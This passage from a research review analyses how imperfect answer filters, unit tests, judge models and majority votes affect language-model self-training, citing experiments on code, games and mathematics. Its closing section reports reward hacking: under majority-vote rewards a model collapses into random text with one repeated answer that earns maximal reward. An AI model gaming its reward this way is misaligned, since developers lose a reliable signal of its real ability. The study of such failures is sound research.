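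The wrong answers were an arbitrary selection of the model's failures. A real filter tends to accept wrong answers of a particular kind, which gives the model a consistent mistake to learn. The false negatives were also mild, since every problem kept its full number of training examples. If a misprint in an answer key makes a filter reject every right answer to a problem, drawing more samples won't add any right answers to the training data.

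All of the noisy filters also ran for only one round. Zhou and colleagues ran a second round only with the strict filter. That round added 2.6 points and raised the number of training problems with a passing program from 527 to 660. In the patterned example from the mathematical models, accuracy rose sharply in the first round and started to fall only in the second, so a one-round experiment would have missed the decline.

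The clean set may also have contained some wrong programs. The experiment counted a program as right if it passed the APPS tests, but He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60% of the programs that pass those tests are wrong. The share is probably lower for the introductory problems that Zhou and colleagues used, because passing programs are usually more likely to be right on problems that are easy for the model. On TACO, another collection of programming problems with tests, He and colleagues found that 96% of a 7-billion-parameter model's passing programs were right at the easiest difficulty level and only 18% at the hardest levels. If some programs in the clean set were wrong, the experiment measured the effect of adding detectable errors to a set that already had some undetected ones.

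### Game projects that only have to launch

Zhou and colleagues ran a second series of experiments on GameCraft-Bench, the game-building benchmark whose judge gave higher art scores to random pictures. A model has to write a complete project for the Godot game engine from a one-paragraph brief. The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B on 111 finished projects from ten families of games. They then tested it on 25 tasks from four other families, where 8.8% of its projects launched without errors.

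One experiment compared two automatic checks. The strict one starts the project and rejects it if the engine reports an error. The loose one only opens and closes the project, and the engine can exit normally even when it can't read the project's code. The loose check accepted 887 of the 888 projects that the model wrote for the training tasks, but only 73 of those 887 passed the strict check.

Training on 67 projects that passed the strict check raised the launch rate from 8.8% to 13.6%. Training on 67 projects that passed the loose check, 54 of them broken, gave a rate of 8.6%, so replacing the filter erased the first-round gain. This agrees with the programming results but gives little information about the exact break-even point. If the gain were proportional to the number of working projects, the 13 that launched would produce a gain of about 0.9 points, and 25 test tasks are too few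 to distinguish that from zero.

The launch rate depended on more than precision. It fell to 5.6% when the researchers instead added 67 exact copies of the original training projects, all of which worked. A developer who saw only this drop might have blamed the filter. In the programming experiment, copies of the model's own programs made up a quarter of the self-generated set and did no harm.

With the strict check, the gains continued for three rounds, and the launch rate reached 42.2%. A project can launch without being the game described in its brief, so Zhou and colleagues also had a judge model read the code and decide whether each project followed its brief. They did not use these verdicts in training.

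| | Launches, per 100 projects | Launches and follows the brief, per 100 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Round 1 | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| Round 2 | 30.9 | 12.4 |
| Round 3 | 42.2 | 14.4 |

Both numbers rose in every round, so the model was not only learning to write empty projects that launch. But if the two columns describe comparable samples, the share of launching projects that followed the brief fell from 57% to 34% over three rounds. If following the brief is the standard, the strict check became less precise even though it never changed. The third round added 11.3 launching projects per hundred, but only 2.0 that also followed the brief. This resembles the patterned example, in which a fixed filter becomes less informative as the model gets better at passing it. Here the useful output was still growing when the experiment ended.

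### The same errors used as rewards

In the programming experiments, false negatives did almost no harm because the filter only decided which answers to include. Zhou and colleagues then used the same two kinds of error in online reinforcement learning, where a rejected answer becomes less likely. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on 50 problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with eight programs per group. One filter rejected a quarter of correct programs, and another accepted a quarter of incorrect ones. Both had a Youden index of 0.75.

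| | No errors | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with nothing to learn from | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| Programs written in training that were actually right | 69.6% | 62.9% | 60.8% |

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all eight programs get the same reward. With an accurate filter, almost half of the groups were like this. False negatives can disrupt groups in which every program is correct. If the filter has a one-in-four chance of rejecting each correct program, there is a 90% chance that it rejects at least one of the eight. If it rejects exactly one, that program's reward is about two and a half standard deviations below the group average, so training strongly discourages a correct answer. False positives can't affect such a group because it has no wrong programs.

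The model trained with false negatives therefore received a stronger training signal than the model with a clean filter, but part of that signal pointed in the wrong direction. On held-out problems, this model scored 1.90 points lower than the model trained with false positives. The confidence interval runs from 5.08 points lower to 0.96 points higher, so the experiment did not establish which error lowers final accuracy more.

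Rad and colleagues found that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same Youden index. However, their model stayed below 21% accuracy, while the model in this experiment was right on 60% to 70% of its training attempts. This could explain why the results differ, because in the GRPO equation, which type of error is more harmful changes at 50% accuracy.

### Training on right, random and wrong answers

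He and colleagues ran a simpler comparison in their work on better tests for programming problems. They had Qwen3-4B write five solutions to each problem and kept the 4,989 problems for which at least one solution passed their tests and at least one failed. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model on one solution per problem, using passing solutions for the first, failing solutions for the second, and solutions picked at random for the third. The table gives the results on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

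| Training data | Pass@1 | Coverage in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Passing solutions | 36.00% | 60.00% |
| Random solutions | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Failing solutions | 34.00% | 54.92% |

All three versions had a lower pass@1 than the original model. Even fine-tuning on passing solutions lowered pass@1 by about 2.5 points, so the filter's errors can account for only part of the decline. Zhou and colleagues started from a model with a pass@1 of 20.4%, which left more room for improvement. The Qwen3-4B in this experiment was already better at programming, and training on a single solution per problem may have disrupted its existing abilities more than it improved them.

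Filtering still helped, since training on passing solutions gave a pass@1 3.25 points higher than training on random ones, and only passing solutions clearly raised coverage. Random solutions did 1.25 points worse than failing ones, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because the test has 105 problems and He and colleagues report one result for each version, without repeated training runs.

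They also trained the original model with reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, using either their own tests or the TACO tests. Pass@1 rose to 39.42% with their tests and fell to 36.95% with the TACO tests. Coverage rose with both, to 64.76% and 57.14% respectively. This is weak evidence that imperfect tests can turn a gain in pass@1 into a loss. On programs by the 7-billion-parameter model, the TACO tests had a precision of 61% and accepted 79% of correct programs, compared with 79% and 92% for their own tests. Because the TACO tests accepted more wrong programs and rejected more correct ones, the experiment can't show which kind of error caused the loss.

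*SelfCodeAlign* (2024) compares similar selections for a model that writes its own programming exercises, solutions and tests. Training on 15,600 random solutions, of which 24% passed their tests, gave a pass@1 of 61.6%. Training on the same number of failing solutions gave 57.9%, and passing solutions did better than random ones. With 27,700 random solutions the score was still 61.6%, so extra unfiltered data did not make up for the missing filter. The three selections ranked in the expected order, unlike in He and colleagues' experiment.

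### Errors injected over several rounds

Experiments that inject errors and then continue for several rounds use much simpler tasks. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model (14 million parameters) to add numbers written with the last digit first. The model first trained on two million correct examples of up to 16 digits. In each round, it answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than in the round before, then trained on its answers along with all the earlier data. Even without a filter, it reached almost perfect accuracy on 100-digit numbers.

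Lee and colleagues then corrupted answers in round 5 or round 20 and ran five more rounds. The model tolerated errors up to a certain level, beyond which its accuracy on longer numbers collapsed. This is closer to a threshold than to the straight line in the programming experiments. One reason may be that mistakes build up across rounds, since a model that makes mistakes on 20-digit sums produces worse training data for 21-digit sums.

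Replacing an answer with a random number did less harm than dropping one of its last digits or changing those digits by one. The researchers based these smaller changes on mistakes the model really makes. Random numbers do less harm because they have no pattern that the model can learn, such as leaving off the final digit. The experiment supports the prediction that systematic errors are more harmful than random ones at the same rate.

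The model also tolerated injected errors better in round 20 than in round 5. It did not correct the mistakes it had trained on, and its accuracy on those problems fell further as the rounds continued. Yet it often still learned to solve longer problems correctly, as if it had memorized the wrong answers as exceptions. The two million correct examples stayed in the training data throughout, which probably helped.

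In a separate test, Lee and colleagues varied how many self-generated answers the model trained on, from 10,000 to one million. If the model was less than 98% accurate on the new problems, training on more answers made it worse, even though it saw the same total number of examples. A larger set exposed the model to many different mistakes instead of repeating a few. This suggests another way that generating more data can make a model worse when nothing removes the errors.

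They also tried incomplete filters on mazes, where the model had to write out the shortest path between two points. Checking that every step followed a real connection worked much better than checking only that the path ended in the right place. The second check accepts any path that reaches the goal, even one that jumps through walls, so its false positives share that shortcut.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* includes a simulation with a stronger systematic error. A simple classifier sorts inputs into ten classes, and the filter approves every answer in a region that covers 70% of the inputs. Outside that region, the filter is fairly reliable. When the filter rejects an answer, a teacher supplies the right label. After eight rounds, the classifier's error rate had fallen from 43.8% to 30.4% when it trained only on the teacher's corrections, but only to 35.6% when it also trained on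 its own accepted answers.

The accepted answers slowed the improvement but did not reverse it, although the paper had suggested they might. The filter estimated that about 4.5% of the answers that reached users were wrong, but the true figure was 29.6%. The simulation is more forgiving than ordinary self-training, where nothing replaces a rejected answer, because the teacher supplies correct labels. Lessons from the region where the filter is reliable could also carry over into the region where it is blind.

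The same paper got worse results in its experiments with real language models. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on a teacher's corrected answers to school-level mathematics problems. The true error rate of the answers that reached users ranged from 14% to 32% across the rounds, while the filter's estimate stayed near 3%. But this was a single training run, and the model learned only from corrections to answers that the filter had rejected. The paper attributes the eventual collapse of such models to training on the hardest problems in an unfamiliar style, which broke the format of their answers. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effect of wrong answers that a filter accepts.

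## Partial credit and wrong answers that still help

A strict filter beat a partial one on the APPS programming problems, but some other studies seem to contradict that result. In one, programs that failed a few tests made better training data than programs that passed them all. In others, models improved after training on only wrong answers. In most of these experiments, however, unlike in self-training, another model wrote the answers, and it was usually more accurate than the model trained on them.

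### Relaxed thresholds with model-written tests

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Command 7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, on programs written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that also wrote the problems and unit tests. Every training set had 70,000 of these programs, another 70,000 from public collections and a small amount of data unrelated to code. They trained each version three times and averaged pass@1 over six benchmarks.

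One study varied the share of its tests that a program had to pass to be kept, from 10% to 100%. In most of the four programming languages, thresholds of 60% to 80% gave better results than 100%. The study reports a gain of 2 to 4 points from softer filtering, a range that also covers experiments in which a judge model replaced the tests.

Whether a lower threshold helped depended on the tests. DeepSeek-V3 wrote three kinds of test suite:

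- For a minimal suite, it saw only the problem description and wrote at least three tests.
- For a structured suite, it also saw a solution and the minimal tests, and aimed for eight tests that covered unusual inputs.
- For a contrastive suite, it saw several solutions and tried to write tests that would make them fail.

On LBPP, one of the harder benchmarks, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% reduced the score by half a point with minimal suites, but raised it by one point with structured suites and by less than that with contrastive ones. These differences are small for three training runs, and the number of tests per suite may explain part of the contrast. A program that fails one of three tests has passed 67%, so a 70% threshold rejects it, as a 100% threshold would. With eight tests, a program can fail two and still meet the 70% threshold.

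Improving the tests made more difference than lowering the threshold. When programs had to pass every test, pass@1 was about 3 points higher with structured suites than with minimal ones, and contrastive suites added another point. The best version scored 7 points above the base model, so changing the test suite accounts for more than half of that gain.

Gureja and colleagues also had two judge models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pick a program for each problem without running any code. Training on their picks worked about as well as training on programs that passed the structured test suites, although only about a third of the selected data was the same.

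### More tests and fewer hard problems

Requiring two tests instead of one raised pass@1 by 3 points. Requiring three or four lowered it again and removed a disproportionate share of the problems that another model rated as hard.

Errors in the tests could cause this shift. Suppose 5% of the tests for easy problems and 20% of those for hard problems have the wrong expected output. If a program has to pass one test, the filter rejects correct programs for 5% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. If it has to pass four, those figures rise to 19% and 59%. DeepSeek-V3 probably also wrote more wrong programs for the hard problems, so even a perfect filter would have removed some hard problems.

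Losing hard problems can hurt performance. Gureja and colleagues built two training sets with a 60% threshold, each with 40% medium problems. One had 40% hard and 20% easy problems, and the other had 20% hard and 40% easy. Training on the set with more hard problems gave a pass@1 score 6 points higher, a larger difference than any they report for a change of threshold. A lower threshold may therefore have helped mainly by letting hard problems back in, but no experiment varied the threshold while keeping the problems fixed.

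In a comparison that held the problems constant, the researchers collected a passing and a failing solution to each of about 41,000 problems, then trained one model on the passing solutions and another on the failing ones. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher. However, the "passing" solutions passed only 85% of their tests on average, and the failing ones passed 5%. The experiment therefore compares mostly working programs with almost completely broken ones, and doesn't show whether requiring solutions to pass 100% of tests is better than requiring 80%. It also leaves out problems that DeepSeek-V3 always solved or never solved.

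### What human programmers found

Gureja and colleagues had programmers check the minimal suites for 300 Python problems. The suites had accepted 200 of the programs and rejected 100. The programmers judged only 21% of the suites correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but missing important cases. They then wrote their own tests, and 49% of the rejected programs passed those written by the junior programmers.

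Agreement between the model-written and human-written tests was 0.07 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If this figure and the 49% describe the same verdicts, about 57% of the accepted programs passed the human tests. Acceptance by a minimal suite would then be very weak evidence that a program was right. The human tests may have been too strict in places, because the programmers were asked to cover error handling that some problems may not have required. Still, junior and senior programmers agreed fairly well (0.77), so inconsistency among the humans explains little of the gap.

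The audit also suggests why a lower threshold did not help with minimal suites. These suites wrongly rejected many programs, but were also too incomplete to distinguish a nearly right program from a badly broken one.

### When a lower threshold recovers right answers

If one test in a suite of eight expects the wrong output, a correct program passes only seven. A filter that requires all eight rejects every correct program for that problem, however many the model writes, while a filter that requires seven accepts them all. The lower threshold still rejects a program with a bug that one of the other tests catches, because such a program fails both that test and the faulty one. If all eight tests are sound, correct programs pass all of them, so lowering the threshold to seven adds only incorrect programs.

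The table applies this to 1,000 programs, each for a different problem. Suppose 500 are right, 100 fail exactly one sound test, and the other 400 fail several.

| Suites with one faulty test | Tests required | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| None | 7 of 8 | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Half | 8 of 8 | 250 | 0 | 100% |
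| Half | 7 of 8 | 500 | 50 | 91% |

The lower threshold reduces precision in both cases, but it adds correct programs only when the tests are faulty. In that case, it doubles the number of correct programs, and all of the additional ones are for problems that had none before. If hard problems have more faulty tests, many of the newly solved problems will be hard ones.

Differences in the tests and in which model wrote the programs can reconcile most of the results. The main known weakness of the APPS tests is that they miss bugs, and a lower threshold can't fix that. DeepSeek-V3's tests also rejected many programs that were probably right, so a lower threshold could recover some of them. A program by DeepSeek-V3 that fails one test may still be better than most of what Command 7B could write, so admitting it would do less harm than admitting a near miss by the model in training.

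A developer can find out which case applies by reading a sample of rejected answers. If many are right, a lower threshold or better tests should help. If nearly all are wrong, a lower threshold will mostly add errors.

### Raising the threshold on a learned reward

ReST, the 2023 translation method by Gulcehre and colleagues, raised the threshold on its learned reward with each training pass, so later passes used fewer translations, of higher predicted quality. The reward score kept rising, but human raters did not rank the model versions in the same order.

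Raising the threshold tends to cause this kind of disagreement because it selects for errors in the reward as well as for quality. Suppose a translation's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Translations that score 10 points above the mean are then, on average, only 5 points above it in true quality. Raising the threshold still improves the training set, but average quality rises only half as much as the average score.

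A systematic error can do more damage, because raising the threshold increases the share of kept answers that the reward model overrates. Unit tests can have the same problem, but a program can't do better than pass them all. A learned reward often has no maximum, so the developer needs human ratings or another independent measure to decide when to stop.

### Wrong answers from a more accurate model

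The most striking result from training on wrong answers comes from *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and an answer checker marked 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned several less accurate models on either the right or the wrong solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with the standard training objective.

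| Student | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on wrong answers | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

Across all four student models and two training objectives, training on wrong answers kept 94.7% of the gain. The result was similar when Gemma3-12B generated the solutions and when the problems came from science instead of mathematics.

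The comparison did not control for difficulty. The wrong answers came from harder problems on average, because problems that Qwen3-4B always solved supplied only right answers and problems that it never solved supplied only wrong ones. There were also 16% more wrong answers than right ones. Both differences could have offset some of the harm from the errors. The researchers did not match the solutions by length, but the two versions of each student wrote answers of similar length after training. The smallest student's answers averaged 1,624 tokens (words or parts of words) after training on wrong answers and 1,567 after training on right ones, compared with 909 before training. A difference in length therefore probably doesn't explain why wrong answers did so well, though learning to write longer solutions may have helped both versions.

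Yu and colleagues argue that the students mainly learned how to set out a long solution. To test this, they had the students solve the training problems again. Qwen3-4B-Base had solved about 13% of them before training. It solved 34.6% after training on wrong answers and 36.4% after training on right ones, so it had not simply memorised the wrong answers. They also trained two larger models only on problems the models already solved at least seven times out of eight. The gains were close to those from a random set of problems, although the models had few new answers to learn.

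Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was right in only 6.9% of its attempts, but it solved 50.5% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on wrong answers almost quadrupled its accuracy per attempt but raised the share of problems solved at least once to just 56.1%. Much of the gain therefore came from more consistently solving problems that the model could already solve occasionally.

Many of the wrong answers were also nearly right. One solution to a long multiplication problem correctly used the fact that most of the terms cancel out, but it began the sequence at 2 instead of 1. The rest of the method was sound. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies most directly to small errors of this kind.

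Adding wrong solutions could even help when right ones were scarce. With 512 right solutions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 20.4%. Adding five wrong solutions for every right one raised this to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew. The researchers made the same number of passes over each training set, so the model trained about six times as much on the larger set, which may explain some of the improvement.

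### Where correctness still matters

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on several kinds of task. Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote the solutions, and the students included the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's best accuracy during training. The column for the untrained model shows its accuracy with four worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on wrong answers |
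|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school-level word problems | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| MATH, competition problems | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Countdown, arithmetic puzzles | 6% | 36% | 16% |

On GSM8K, training on wrong answers worked slightly better than training on right ones, but each training set had only 594 solutions. The wrong answers also probably covered harder problems, because they could only come from problems that the larger model sometimes failed, while the right ones were a random sample.

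Right answers had a clear advantage on Countdown, where the task is to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The other two students, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, showed the same pattern. A wrong solution to a word problem may set up the right equation and make a mistake at the end, while a wrong Countdown solution can show the rules and the format but not a successful search for the target.

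Chandra and colleagues also emphasise that training on a model's wrong answers often works better than training on correct solutions written by people. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B reached 40% with the wrong answers and 29% with the human solutions. The wording differed as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness. Having the larger model paraphrase human solutions to the MATH problems, without changing their content, raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% after training on the larger model's own right answers. The human solutions seem to have been at a disadvantage because their style was unfamiliar to the model being trained.

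### Slightly wrong and completely wrong reasoning

Chandra and colleagues tested how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate by training Gemma-2-2B on a mix of correct solutions and deliberately flawed ones written by Gemma-2-27B-IT. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of the number of lemons, then divides by a cube root, and arrives at 9.26 instead of 3.

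| Share of deliberately flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before training, the model scored 17% with worked examples in its prompt and 12% without them. Compared with 17%, the gain from training almost disappears when a quarter of the solutions are flawed, and it becomes a loss before half are flawed. Compared with 12%, the gain lasts until about three quarters are flawed.

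The model tolerated ordinary mistakes much better than deliberate ones. Training entirely on ordinary wrong answers gave an accuracy of 19%, about the same as training on a set with 25% deliberately flawed solutions. In a small sample of ordinary wrong answers, the researchers found only minor problems in six of ten from Gemma-2-27B-IT and seven of ten from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage, since a filter that lets through arithmetic slips may do little harm, while one that lets through invented formulas at the same rate could wipe out the gain.

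### Smaller and less accurate generators

If a student's gains depend mainly on the quality of its teacher, wrong answers from a weaker teacher should help less. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trained large Qwen2.5 models on solutions by smaller ones that, unlike the large models, had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each small model wrote one solution per problem, and students trained on only the right solutions, only the wrong ones, or all of them. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science.

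| Student | Generator | Student before | Generator's accuracy | Right only | Unfiltered | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7% | 30.9% | 50.8% | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.9% | 50.5% | 53.2% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.9% | 54.7% | 59.8% | 58.7% | 55.9% |

Wrong answers produced 65% of the gain from right ones in the first row, 83% in the second and 81% in the third. The study calls these generators weak because they are smaller than the students. But the 1.5B model was as accurate as its student, and the other two were much more accurate than theirs, so the last two rows belong with the experiments on more accurate teachers. The first row is the most relevant to self-training, and wrong answers kept the smallest share of the gain there.

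Because the study used one solution per problem, the right and wrong sets had no problems in common. The wrong answers presumably came from harder problems, and the study did not match the sets by difficulty, length or size. It also found that student models wrote longer solutions after this training. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average solution length rose from 883 to 1,546 tokens after training on the 1.5B model's unfiltered solutions.

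The researchers also used a 0.5-billion-parameter generator that was clearly less accurate than its student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Filtering made a much larger difference here.

| Benchmark | Generator's accuracy | Student before | Unfiltered | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 32.2% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 9.8% | 25.6% | 16.3% | 29.3% |
| Minerva Math | 9.9% | 13.6% | 26.8% | 36.4% |
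| AMC | 22.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 42.5% |

Training on unfiltered solutions made the student worse on three of these four benchmarks, while training on correct solutions improved it on all four. On MATH, filtering changed an 8-point loss into a 9-point gain. The AMC test has only 40 questions, so its differences amount to one or two answers, but the other results are harder to attribute to chance. Wrong answers appear to do harm when the student has little else to learn from the generator's solutions.

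A generator's usefulness depended on more than its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 71.2% on MATH when trained on unfiltered solutions from the 1.5B model, but 67.2% when trained on unfiltered solutions from a 32B model that had not gone through reinforcement learning, even though the 32B model was more accurate on the AMC questions. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the step-by-step structure the smaller model had learned, an explanation similar to Yu and colleagues'.

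### A model's own wrong answers

The most direct evidence about self-training is in an appendix to *Shape of Thought*. Chandra and colleagues had three models write their own solutions to the MATH problems, then trained each model on either its correct or its incorrect solutions. The figures are again the best accuracy reached during training, and the first column gives the untrained model's score with whichever prompt worked better.

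| Model | Before training | Trained on its own wrong answers | Trained on its own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 15% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 55% |

The models gained 2 to 4 points from training on their own right answers and almost nothing from training on their own wrong ones. These gains are based on the best score during training, which slightly inflates every result, so the true effect of the wrong answers may be zero or negative. Averaged over all of training, each model scored 2 points higher with right answers than with wrong ones.

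Problem difficulty probably doesn't explain this lead. Gemma-2-2B produced right answers to only 1,295 of the 7,500 problems and wrong answers to 7,044. Its right answers must have come mostly from the easier problems, which would normally make them less useful for training.

Two of the models did improve on their scores without worked examples in the prompt, which were 12% for Gemma-2-2B and 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on its own wrong answers may therefore teach a model the expected answer format, but a few examples in the prompt do the same. Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 53% without examples, so it had little to gain this way.

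These results agree with the programming experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by He and colleagues, where an unselected set of a model's own failed programs did not raise pass@1. A model's own wrong answer contains a mistake and nothing the model couldn't already write, whereas a teacher's wrong answer can contain a method that the student would rarely have found for itself.

The exception is a near miss that the filter has selected, such as the partly working APPS programs that raised pass@1. The tests had selected the model's better attempts, so the training set was better than the model's usual output. Partial credit can help a model learn from its own errors as long as better answers get higher grades.

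The odds model overestimates the harm from wrong answers. It predicts that a model trained only on its own wrong answers will fall to zero accuracy, but none of these models came close to that. Fine-tuning seems to change a model's general behavior more than it teaches the model to copy individual answers, at least in a single round. None of the experiments with known-wrong answers went on to train the new model on its own output, so they don't show whether small errors would accumulate.

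## Filters without an answer key: lucky guesses, majority votes and self-judgement

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which errors entered the training set or could count them with an answer key. Developers without a key often filter by taking a vote among the model's answers or asking the model to judge them. These filters tend to miss the mistakes the model is prone to. A milder version of the problem appears even with a perfect key, when the model can guess the right answer.

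### Lucky guesses

Zelikman and colleagues warned in their STaR paper that tasks with a high chance of guessing right, such as true-or-false questions, "yield many poor rationales". They left open how to filter these out. When the task was adding numbers, a mistake in the working almost always led to a wrong sum. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a blind guess is right 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question raise that to about 30%. GPT-J started at 36.6% accuracy, so much of its first training set may have come from lucky guesses.

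Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 questions out of 100 and guesses blindly on the other 60.

| Answer format | Lucky guesses accepted | Total accepted | Share with unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended number | about 0 | 40 | about 0% |
| Five options | 12 | 52 | 23% |
| True or false | 30 | 70 | 43% |

The answer key is perfect in all three cases, but as a filter for sound reasoning it has a false-positive rate of 20% with five options and 50% with two. These false positives matter because the model trains on its whole response, which is mostly reasoning, and reasoning that reached the right option by luck will do no better than chance on the next question.

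STaR still worked well on CommonsenseQA despite a fair number of lucky guesses. But when Zelikman and colleagues made the model's word choices more random to collect more right answers, the resulting models performed worse. More of the right answers came with wrong reasoning, and in the addition task the reasoning degenerated into meaningless text.

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) uses PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems, to test the effect of lucky guesses. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a list of rules, often about invented categories ("Every wumpus is feisty"). The researchers connected LLaMA 13B to a theorem prover through a tool called LogicGuide. The model translates the rules into formal statements, and whenever it writes a formal deduction, the tool allows only steps that follow from those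 statements. A correct answer is certified if every step leading to it is one of these formal deductions.

They ran two rounds of STaR on 200 problems with three different training sets:

- Training on all right answers written without the tool gave no meaningful improvement.
- Training on all right answers written with the tool raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round.
- Training only on certified right answers raised it to as much as 86%.

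The second set still contained lucky guesses, because the model sometimes took a few valid steps and then guessed. The difference between 80% and 86% is the best estimate of how much those guesses hurt performance, since both sets used the tool, though the certified set was presumably smaller. The first set's failure is harder to interpret because that set lacked both the tool and the stricter filter. Certification can also go wrong if the model mistranslates a rule, but across the paper's main tests, models using the tool formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions.

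GPT-3.5 Turbo, a stronger model than LLaMA, did gain from training on unchecked reasoning. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned it on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic problems, then tested it on ReClor, which contains four-option questions from standardised exams. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 58.3% when the solutions were written without the tool that checks reasoning, and to 65% when they were written with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers probably rested on sound reasoning more often than LLaMA's did.

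Training with a perfect key can even make the reasoning worse while the answers improve. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for right answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its answer accuracy rose from 84.5% to 87.4%, but the share of solutions whose reasoning OpenAI's o4-mini judged correct fell from 79.2% to 73.6%. The trained model tended to discuss every option at length and made mistakes about the ones it rejected. A filter that checks only the final answer misses these mistakes, just as it misses lucky guesses.

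### One round of majority voting

Majority voting replaces the answer key with the model's most common answer. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) used it in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* with PaLM 540B, a large Google model. The model wrote several solutions to each training question, and the researchers kept every solution that reached the most common answer. One round of fine-tuning on these solutions raised accuracy from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K and from 90.0% to 94.4% on OpenBookQA, a science quiz.

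The vote was a fairly good filter on these questions. A single answer from PaLM to a GSM8K test question was right 56.5% of the time, and the most common answer was right 74.4% of the time. On the training questions, the most common answer was more likely to be right when it had more votes. Huang and colleagues kept every solution that reached the most common answer, so each winning answer supplied as many training examples as it had votes. As a result, wrong winners made up a smaller share of the training set than of the questions.

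Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most answers are wrong. Consider two problems:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40% | 35% |
| Most common wrong answer | 15% | 45% |
| Other wrong answers | 45% | 20% |
| Share of right answers accepted | 100% | 0% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 0% | 69% |
| Youden index | 1.00 | −0.69 |

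The majority vote is a perfect filter on problem A, but on problem B it keeps the wrong answer and rejects the correct one. Drawing more samples for problem B only makes that result more certain.

Under the odds model, accuracy would rise to 100% on problem A and fall to zero on problem B. Overall accuracy would therefore stop rising at the share of problems on which the vote is right, which is 74.4% for PaLM on GSM8K. The trained model exceeded this limit, so what it learned on some problems must have helped it with others.

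### Repeated voting and collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes as rewards in online reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer to its problem and 0 if it didn't. The model changed after every step, so the majority answers used as labels changed too.

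The researchers trained on three sets of mathematics problems and tested on three sets of competition problems kept out of training. Accuracy peaked at about twice its starting level with each training set. With two of the sets, MATH and past problems from the American competition AIME, the peak was about the same as with true labels. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true labels and reached about 75% of the final accuracy with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, about halfway through the first pass over the problems, and then collapsed, while training with true labels continued to improve the model. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH, but only after more than two passes.

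The reward rose suddenly as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward, since 32 identical answers all agree with their majority. A small penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent the collapse.

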